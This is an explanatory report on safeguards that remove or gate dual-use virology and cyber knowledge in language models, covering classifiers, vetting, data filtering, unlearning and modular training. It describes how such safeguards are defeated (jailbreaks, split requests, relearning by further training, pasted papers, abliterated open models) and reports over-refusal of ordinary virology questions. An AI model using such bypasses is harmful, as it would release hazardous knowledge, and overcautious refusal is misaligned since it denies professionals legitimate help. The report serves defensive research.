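# Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models while keeping it available to vetted professionals

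## Why knowledge removed from a model is missing for every user

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn a lot of specialist knowledge from their training text. Some of it is dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how a virus evades immunity or how to exploit a software flaw. To prevent misuse, developers can keep this knowledge out of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or they can leave the weights alone and control what the deployed system will say. Removal is harder for an attacker to undo, but a company normally serves all its customers from copies of the same weights, so the removed knowledge is unavailable to virologists and security engineers as well as criminals.

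*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives this example of a request: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher needs the answer to decide which part of a virus a vaccine should present to the immune system. Someone who wants a virus that existing immunity fails to recognise needs the same answer. If both type the same words, a safeguard that looks only at the words cannot treat them differently, however good it becomes. Only facts about the sender can distinguish them, and the sender's own account is weak evidence because anyone can type "I work on vaccines". Attackers can also exploit such questions by splitting a request that any safeguard would refuse into a series of mundane ones.

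*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a real case in which a user drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project would identify viral genes that shut down a host defence and confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus in mice. Anthropic's screening let the work through because the stated aim was a weaker virus, although the same findings would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the genes' effect. The account turned out to belong to a reseller relaying requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its case studies meant harm, so the case shows how little the text reveals about a user, not that there was a weapons plot. The company concludes that in highly technical fields a classifier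 "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that providers will need information about accounts and institutions.

### The path of a request

Companies arrange their safeguards differently. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes one arrangement in enough detail to trace what would happen to the antibody question.

A user's question arrives under an account whose record includes their verified status, so the provider's servers can look up their access tier, a level of permission that the provider grants after vetting. This check is only as reliable as the match between person and account. In its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for looser safeguards, Anthropic approves one organisation at a time, and approval does not carry over to the applicant's other organisations. The system therefore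 cannot recognise an approved researcher who asks from a different organisation's account.

The input classifier comes next. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them. It reads the text of the antibody question, which doesn't include the sender's credentials. But the software around it has the account record, so the provider can set a different threshold for a vetted user or skip the classifier altogether. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes exemptions of this kind. Staff vet applicants by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects information.

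For everyone else, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026 it was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and virology was still among the subjects that triggered this fallback. So the vaccine researcher may well get an answer, but from the weaker model.

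If the question passes, it reaches the main model, whose weights are the same for every sender. The model can respond to claims in the conversation but cannot check them. A provider could include the user's verified status in the instructions sent with each request and train the model to heed it. Wybitul thinks this is possible in theory, but expects such a system to be more opaque and less modular than one that makes the same check in an external classifier. Instructions also cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack unless the missing literature is pasted into them.

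An output classifier then examines the answer. Earlier versions judged each answer in isolation, which left a vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. To limit the computation this takes, Anthropic runs a very lightweight detector on the main model's internal activity for all traffic and uses a stronger classifier only for suspicious exchanges, which adds about 1% to the computation. As at the input stage, the classifier cannot infer from the text whether a user is verified, but the provider can apply different settings to different accounts.

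Finally, Anthropic logs all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability and keeps it for 30 days. The company can search the log for attacks that stretch over many requests, and it can use slower, more powerful classifiers because no user is waiting. Investigators can read the log alongside the account record and close an account, but they cannot recall an answer the model has already given. Because they need stored traffic to review, Anthropic requires data retention for its Cyber Verification Program. Zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers, has legitimate uses, but one platform in Anthropic's case studies used it to hide requests from virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve.

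### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

Unlike an account permission or a classifier threshold, an edit to the weights that all users share cannot change from one request to the next. Developers can make such edits in several ways, which have quite different effects on the knowledge.

Data filtering means leaving documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them. This produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) consider filtering robust against attempts to extract the knowledge, though they expect an attacker with substantially more data or computing power to recover some of it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's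 AI Security Institute, reports that filtering protein models' training data was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against further training.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, so the developer does not have to retrain the model from scratch. Its known weakness is relearning, in which training on a few examples can rapidly bring the knowledge back.

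Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests. The habit of declining sits in the weights, and so does the knowledge.

All of these can look from the outside like a model that will not help, but Lee, Han and Yun (2026) show in *Mark, Don't Erase* that they behave differently. The researchers made several versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, including one with an unlearning method called RMU and one with ordinary refusal training. They asked each version a set of hazardous biology questions and a set of ordinary virology questions from a general knowledge test. Neither set had multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the answers.

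| Version of the model | Hazardous questions: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Ordinary virology: correct | Ordinary virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Unlearned (RMU) | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Refusal-trained | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

The unlearned model almost never refused. It gave wrong answers instead, and it also did so more often on ordinary virology questions, where a working scientist would get no warning that the answers were wrong. The refusal-trained model refused nearly half of the ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues ran each version only once in this format, so a gap of three points between two methods means little, but the gap between 0.4% and 94.7% refusals is too large to dismiss for that reason.

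If a model has the knowledge a vetted virologist needs but was trained to withhold it, the provider has to remove that restriction, for instance by serving her a version without that part of the training. If the knowledge is missing, someone has to restore it through further training or send her to another model. Exempting her from every classifier helps very little if she is still using a filtered model.

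After unlearning, the knowledge is missing for customers who can only send the model questions, but someone who holds the weights and can train them further can often recover it. This is close to the worst combination, because it withholds the knowledge from professionals without reliably keeping it from capable attackers.

The losses on ordinary virology also have a common cause, entanglement, meaning that dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in a way that stops a developer from removing one without damaging the other. Lee and colleagues looked at the model's internal representation of each question just before it answered. Of the ordinary virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. They measured this after compressing the representations from 5,120 dimensions to two, which may exaggerate the overlap, but there is no obvious boundary between the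 two kinds of question.

### What can vary inside the model

A provider can still make the model work differently for different users by altering its activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from its permanent weights and the text while it handles a request. Altering them for one request does not affect the next.

A model with weights θ assigns a probability P(y | q; θ) to each possible answer y to a question q. Unlearning replaces θ with new weights θ′, so everyone who asks q then gets an answer drawn from P(y | q; θ′), which doesn't depend on who is asking. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a permission class p, so that the probability depends on both q and p. The method leaves the weights unchanged and enforces p by pushing the model's activations towards a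 region typical of what that class may see. *Permit* (2026) describes another method that enforces permissions during generation. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on questions for company departments such as finance and legal, a very different subject from weapons knowledge.

Extra input can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues mainly propose marking hazardous sentences with a special token, a symbol that only the provider's software can properly insert. They train the model to answer a hazardous question when the token is present and refuse it otherwise, so the same weights behave in two ways. Typing the token into a question did not help a would-be attacker, and refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But the researchers had to assume that attackers don't have the weights, because their method deliberately teaches the model the dangerous answers.

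A permanent weight edit applies to every user, whereas a provider can change the activations during a request for some users and not others. Changing the activations requires the knowledge to remain in the weights, so that the provider can reveal or withhold it.

### Easy exceptions and strong protection

With any of these safeguards, if a provider can lift the control for a professional by changing a setting, the knowledge is still in the model and available to an attacker who gets past the control. The attacker might use a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report also lists two other routes, abuse of trusted users' exemptions and theft of the model's weights, and describes both as unlikely.

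Testing can partly show how much protection a removable control gives. The report describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them managed all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. That is a real obstacle, but a skilled person can overcome it in a couple of working weeks, and Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it put into service were smaller and might be less robust. Someone who gets past such a barrier has access to the model's full knowledge, perhaps in degraded form, but would find much less if the model had been well filtered.

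When a provider is too cautious, biologists, security researchers and doctors are affected most. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Security researchers have complained too, and the news site CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the model's safeguards were blocking routine defensive work. Doctors routinely ask about poisons, pathogens and drugs. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August partly to help them, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. That correction took several weeks. A new classifier would not have helped doctors if the knowledge had been missing from the model's weights.

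Developers have three ways to restore the knowledge for these groups without giving it to everybody. One is to serve a model variant, a separately trained copy with its own weights. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard, because a public model trained on filtered data never contains the sensitive knowledge in the professionals' model. The obstacle is expense, because each capability profile, the set of sensitive domains switched on, needs its own model, and four domains make sixteen possible profiles. In practice a company would choose a few. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a model called GPT-Rosalind that the company offers to vetted developers and US government partners.

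A developer can also share most of the weights among all users and restrict access to the rest. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains after the base model and loads on top of it. Many adapters can use one base model, which reduces deployment costs, but they may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a field in its original training. A module is part of the network that the developer builds in from the start to hold one domain's knowledge and can switch off later. Roland and colleagues propose a method called GRAM for training such modules. Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models.

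The remaining option is to keep one complete model and vary only the deployment controls. Anthropic does this with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This is the cheapest way to make an exception, but it also depends most on the classifiers and the vetting.

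## Filtered and unlearned models: one restriction for everybody

The simplest arrangement is to give every customer the same restricted model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few public tests of whether data filtering can produce such a model. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text without documents related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

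### Filtering out one subject

The filter had to process about half a billion documents with little computation, so its first stage is a word list. The researchers started from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had picked out as relevant to biological threats. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the papers and prune the list, which left 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the rest, and the filter discards those above a threshold. The whole procedure adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

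Most of the tests used two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list catches, which is 8.4% of documents in the main training run. The weak filter does the same in the main run but uses the classifier in a final stage of training on better text, where it discards about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics close to bioweapons work, written so that the answers are not themselves dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, so they dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.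 For general knowledge they used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, along with three tests of reading and common sense.

| Training data | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

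The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but still scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because a model can still eliminate implausible answers. General performance hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean much.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out that text lowered the score on dangerous questions by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, which sounds larger, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. By the same calculation, O'Brien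 and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin above chance with the options shown and all of it with the options hidden. The models and questions differ too much to rank the two filters.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score was a poor guide to its usefulness. Their most accurate classifier, a large model given written instructions, needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they used it as a second check after a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which they had tested the large classifier.

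### Trying to train the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them further on the kind of papers the filter was built to catch, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. They report that earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. They also tested a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous topics. It quickly lost its effect even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia text.

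This is good evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out more thoroughly than a later edit removes it. But it doesn't show how well a determined attacker would do, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers say other attacks would probably recover more. The AI Security Institute was also more doubtful about durability in its study of protein models.

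The same resistance is a problem for a provider who later wants to give virologists a complete model. If training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers doesn't bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one, a short round of extra training to make a version for professionals probably won't either. This is an inference from small models, though, and a large company could do far more training than these researchers did.

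### Giving the facts back as documents

A filtered model can still use information about the filtered subject when it appears in the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of papers on that subject and had another language model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well.

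This is an obvious weakness in preventing misuse, but it also suggests a way to serve professionals. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the model filtered and letting it search databases of dual-use documents only when it is working for a trusted user. They did not build such a system. For the antibody question, the provider's software would presumably check the researcher's account, search a restricted collection for papers on viral surface proteins, and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. The model would then answer from those passages. Everyone would use the same weights, and the provider would control each account's access to the document collection.

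The experiment supports part of this idea by showing that a filtered model can use a fact supplied in its prompt. A document collection could therefore plausibly restore facts such as which mutation an experiment produced or which protein an antibody binds. But the questions become trivial once the model has the abstract, so they test reading. A virologist also wants help noticing that two papers contradict each other, working out why a cell culture died, or deciding which paper to look for in the first place. A model presumably learns that kind of judgement from many thousands of documents, and a few passages in a prompt may not replace it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure this, but their further-training result is consistent with it, since the filtered models were still behind even after training on the papers.

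Better models might close the gap by reasoning from general biology, which would help the virologist but also weaken the filter. A commenter on a forum post by O'Brien (2026) objected that the abilities a model would need to reconstruct dangerous knowledge are the ones that make it useful elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless training data.

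The document collection would need protection too. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that search indexes, caches and an AI agent's long-term memory can bring back information that a developer has removed from the model. If an assistant saved its notes on a restricted paper to a laboratory's shared workspace, unvetted colleagues could retrieve them.

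Locking the collection may also offer limited protection. The papers in the experiment came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker could find many of them and paste them in. Unless the literature itself is restricted, as some have proposed for pathogen data, the collection mainly saves professionals from having to search. The provider would still need classifiers to catch dangerous passages that unvetted users paste in.

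Circuit breaking is another defence. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even with the abstract in front of them, although no model withstood further training combined with pasted abstracts. Circuit breaking would also stop the model from using the virologist's restricted documents. The researchers implemented it with adapters, so a provider could perhaps leave those out when serving vetted users, but they didn't try this.

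### Unlearning and the overlap problem

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer with a finished model can instead try unlearning, which would ideally produce a model indistinguishable from one never trained on the dangerous material. But developers often don't know which documents gave a model a particular skill, so most methods increase the model's errors on a sample of dangerous text while trying to preserve its performance on a sample of harmless text.

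Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to do this without damaging neighbouring knowledge. The method starts from pairs of questions, one hazardous and one harmless, from the same field. Checking that a software patch works and exploiting the flaw it fixes would be such a pair. Ronchetti ran the harmless questions through the model and recorded the activations entering certain layers, each of which is a long list of numbers, h. He then found the directions that account for 95% of this harmless activity. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, the matrix

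P = I − VVᵀ

strips out the part of any activation that lies along them. Ronchetti trained the model to get worse at predicting text about cyberattacks, but allowed only changes to the weights of the form ΔW·P. For a harmless activation that lies entirely along the protected directions, P·h is zero, so the change has no effect on it. The protected directions took up only about 8% of the available dimensions in the layers he edited, which would seem to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

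He tried the method on four small open models with three to four billion parameters. Compliance here means answering a hazardous question instead of refusing it.

| Model | Hazardous questions: compliance, before → after | Hazardous multiple choice: correct, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
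| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

The same procedure cut compliance by more than four fifths on Qwen and by less than a quarter on Gemma. Entanglement is a plausible reason. The method can only change what hazardous questions do not share with harmless ones, so it would have less effect on Gemma if the two overlap more there. Ronchetti did not test this explanation, and the compliance figures are a poor way to judge it because they measure refusals. Qwen still answered nearly as many hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly as before. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model towards refusals it already tended to give. That fits the result for SmolLM, which almost never refused before or after the procedure.

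Granite is a clearer case of entanglement because it did lose the hazardous knowledge. It lost about 77% of its margin above chance on the hazardous questions and about 73% on MMLU. When Ronchetti protected 99% of the harmless activity instead of 95%, MMLU recovered to 43.3%, but the hazardous score rose back to 33.3%. General knowledge fell in every configuration where hazardous knowledge fell substantially.

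Further training often undoes what unlearning achieves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as often a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there, and many unlearning methods seem to have the same weakness. Ronchetti reports that his method resisted 100 steps of further training on related text, while a version without the protected directions regained half of what it had lost in 30 steps. But the method had lowered Qwen's score by only about 23 questions out of 1,987, so there was little to regain. A simpler attack, putting one harmless question and its answer before a hazardous request, worked better and raised the unlearned Qwen's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%.

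### What a vetted virologist loses

Nobody has directly measured what she loses when a model is filtered. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the dangerous subjects. That is reasonable for a check on unintended damage, but it excludes the subjects she works in.

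The researchers printed a random sample of the documents that even the weak filter removed, which gives some idea of what she would miss. It includes a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a report on lung transplant rejection and an encyclopedia entry on combination antibiotics. It also includes documents about a cancelled basketball tournament and oil prices, both of which mention COVID-19. "Inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells" are on the word list. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of all the documents it flagged were false positives.

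O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers would fix much of this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, which might keep most of the hepatitis paper in the training data. The study reports that this works even with imperfect labels. Token filtering would still remove the facts a developer targets, some of which she also needs.

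Chen and colleagues tested knowledge a little closer to the virologist's field. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss on harmless chemistry and biology questions, but when they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in those two subjects. Their filter also removed the smallest amount of dangerous knowledge, and general science questions are very different from the ones a working virologist asks.

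At least one study has measured this directly for unlearning. Lee and colleagues' RMU model answered over a quarter fewer ordinary virology questions correctly than the original model. Ronchetti's "accuracy" figure measures whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. All four models kept 99.8% or more of this "accuracy" on harmless partner questions, including Granite, which scored 99.8% after losing most of its general knowledge. The unlearning text was also about cyberattacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about virology.

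A restricted document collection seems likely to help a filtered model more than an unlearned one. The filtered models used the abstracts they were given, but circuit breaking, which researchers often group with unlearning methods, interfered with the use of provided abstracts. It is unclear whether RMU or Ronchetti's method would do the same.

### When the weights leave the company

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. These developers have no accounts to check or logs to search, and they cannot recall the copies. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary, suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when users must use interfaces that the developer monitors.

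Refusal training remains in published weights, but people remove it. A pilot test of closed and open models, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to stop them refusing. Safeguards can also fail without being removed. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

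That leaves suppressing the knowledge itself, which developers have begun to do. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for an open-weight model in 2025, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported. Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of publishing its weights. The company had removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the practice tasks used in later training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the announcement, says the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The filtered model was still better at this than its predecessor.

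A drop of nine and a half points offers little protection. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and much of hacking is programming, so entanglement may be the cause here too. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as unsettled whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive security. The biology results may not carry over to hacking.

O'Brien has become less confident about filtering for open models. In his 2026 post he writes that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety", because attackers can retrain the model or paste in the missing documents, and he worries that his own paper gave too optimistic a picture. In 2025 he and his colleagues had played down the risk from pasted documents because someone who can find them can read them without a model's help. He now thinks this reasoning suited the era of chatbots and is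 outdated now that AI agents can carry out work. He can program, yet he gets much more done by having agents run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, an attacker who already has the right papers could gain a lot from an agent that works through them.

The virologist benefits from the same openness. She can run a filtered open model on her own machines and give it whatever papers she has, without applying for access.

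Stolen weights should behave much like published ones, although none of these experiments simulated a theft. The thief would avoid the provider's classifiers, account checks and logs, and would get whatever knowledge the weights contain. If the provider had filtered the model and kept the sensitive documents in a separate system, the thief would have to steal the documents too or assemble a substitute from public papers. If the model were unfiltered, stealing the weights would be enough. Anyone able to steal a leading company's weights could probably also afford much more than two graphics processors for 17 hours, and O'Brien and colleagues' results don't show how well a filtered model would resist an attack with that much computing power.

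## GRAM: one trained model with removable knowledge modules

With filtering, a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from the public has to train two models. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is an attempt to provide both kinds of access from a single training run. Roland and colleagues, a team mostly from the consultancy AE Studio working with Anthropic, published it in July 2026. Their network stores specialised virology knowledge in small blocks of extra neurons, which the provider can switch off for most customers.

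### From gradient routing to modules

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. After each batch, the training software calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and uses the gradient of the loss to work out a small change to each weight that would have reduced it. Normally every weight changes a little after every batch, so knowledge of any one subject ends up spread across the network.

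Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of these changes depending on the text. If only one part of the network can learn from text about a subject, deleting that part afterwards should remove what the network learned about that subject. In one test they routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal activity, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. The researchers call this absorption. Once part of the network has become useful for a subject, it also helps to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

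Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "COVID", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, and the loss rose more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology. The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and attacked it with two biology documents. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The model had lost some virology knowledge, but a provider could hardly switch those neurons on and off between customers if the model needed repairs each time.

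Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. During training they ran some of the general text with the dedicated weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and dedicated a small part of each layer to biology. After they deleted that part, the model was worse at biology than models that were trained on filtered text and equally good at general subjects. This is possible because articles outside the biology category also contain some biology. A filter leaves those articles in, while absorption sends part of what the model learns from them into the dedicated weights.

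Bringing this model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of further training on biology. A strictly filtered model took just as many, while a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Lee and colleagues tested, took 13 million. The approach slowed the learning of general subjects by about 5%. Shilov and colleagues also noted that a single run of this kind produces two models, one with the dedicated weights and one without, and that trusted users could have the complete one.

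### How GRAM trains and switches its modules

GRAM extends this to several domains. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a set of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places one small module per sensitive domain beside it. With four domains, the output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ holds virology, a vetted virologist gets the settings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the public gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the main test each module was a tenth as wide as the core block and had about 49 million weights across all layers.

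The training software knows which dataset each batch of text came from, and it uses that label to decide what runs and what learns. These are the settings from the test with 800 million parameters, where "core" also covers the attention layers and all other shared weights:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General, about 80% of batches | Core | Core |
| General, about 20% of batches | Core and one module picked at random | Core and that module |
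| Virology, about half of batches | Core and virology module | Virology module |
| Virology, the other half | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |

The randomly picked module is there to keep general performance steady whichever modules are on. When the researchers left it out of training, general performance dropped as soon as they switched a module on. When they included one in every batch, the core came to depend on having a module present.

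Roland and colleagues update the core, meaning the general-purpose weights, on domain text with a set probability, which was 0.5 in this test and 0.3 in a smaller one. They also drew virology text three times as often as its share of the data. These settings imply that the core learned from about 1.5 times as many virology batches as in ordinary training. Anthropic's summary for general readers simplifies this by describing the core as temporarily frozen while only the virology module learns.

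So the separation more likely comes from absorption, since the virology module is present whenever virology text appears and can take over the specialised part of the prediction. The separation can't come from keeping virology text away from the core. The researchers say they have not yet investigated absorption directly.

To serve the public, the provider sets the virology switch to 0, and the model needs no repair afterwards. The provider's software controls the switch, so nothing a user types can change it. A jailbreak that defeats refusal training would still reach a model without its virology module, which is an advantage over classifiers. The switch doesn't protect against an impostor with a vetted account or a thief who copies the complete weights, including the modules. A provider could reduce the risk of theft by keeping the modules off the servers that handle public traffic.

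### Measuring what a model has lost

The researchers judge all of this by loss, but a given difference in loss means different things for different subjects and sizes of model. They therefore convert it into a compute ratio, which compares each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. If L⁻¹(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach loss ℓ on some kind of text, then

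compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 3,000 steps. That model's compute ratio on virology is 3,000 / 10,000 = 0.3. A model that matches the finished baseline has a ratio of 1. The ratio can exceed 1 because the researchers fit a smooth curve to the baseline's progress and extend it. A good result is a ratio near 1 for general text and for domains that are switched on, and as low as possible for domains that are switched off.

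A score of 0.5 does not mean that half the knowledge is gone. Models learn fastest at the start of training, so a half-trained baseline can be nearly as good as a finished one. For example, if the loss were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, it would be only about 7% higher halfway through training than at the end.

### Children's stories

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a tiny model with 26 million parameters on two million computer-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics got their own modules: deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, the researchers also trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept only one of them.

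GRAM matched the filtered models closely. On alien stories it scored 0.99 with the module on and 0.69 with it off, and the filtered models' scores were the same to two decimal places. The module also changed what the model wrote. Given the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the module was on and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

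GRAM worked less well on the topic of bygone eras. Roland and colleagues report that it scored 0.93 with the module on and 0.90 with it off, a difference within the margin of error. Filtering out the stories on that topic also gave a score of 0.90. This is a harmless case of entanglement, since a model can presumably learn nearly everything it needs to write about the past from the other 44 topics, which left little for either method to remove.

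In the story experiments, updating the core on domain text improved the model but made removal less thorough. When the researchers always froze the core on this text, the model scored 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on topics that were on and 0.69 on topics that were off. When they never froze it, the scores rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. A provider who wants more thorough removal has to accept a model that is somewhat worse at everything, including the subjects its vetted customers pay for.

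GRAM still worked with 20 topics instead of four. An older modular design called DEMix, which has no large core that is always on, did badly, scoring 0.25 on general stories, apparently because each module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the text.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The 800-million-parameter experiment is closer to the real problem. The researchers trained the model on 16 billion tokens of general text, made up of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp. Lisp is an uncommon programming language, and it stood in for a specialised or private body of code.

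They compared GRAM with four alternatives:

- Filtering, with a separate model trained from scratch for each capability profile.
- LoRA, a common type of adapter. The researchers trained a filtered model first, froze it, and then trained one adapter per domain, each the same size as a GRAM module.
- Full finetuning, which starts from the same kind of filtered model but makes a complete copy for each domain and trains all of its weights.
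- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the unwanted subjects.

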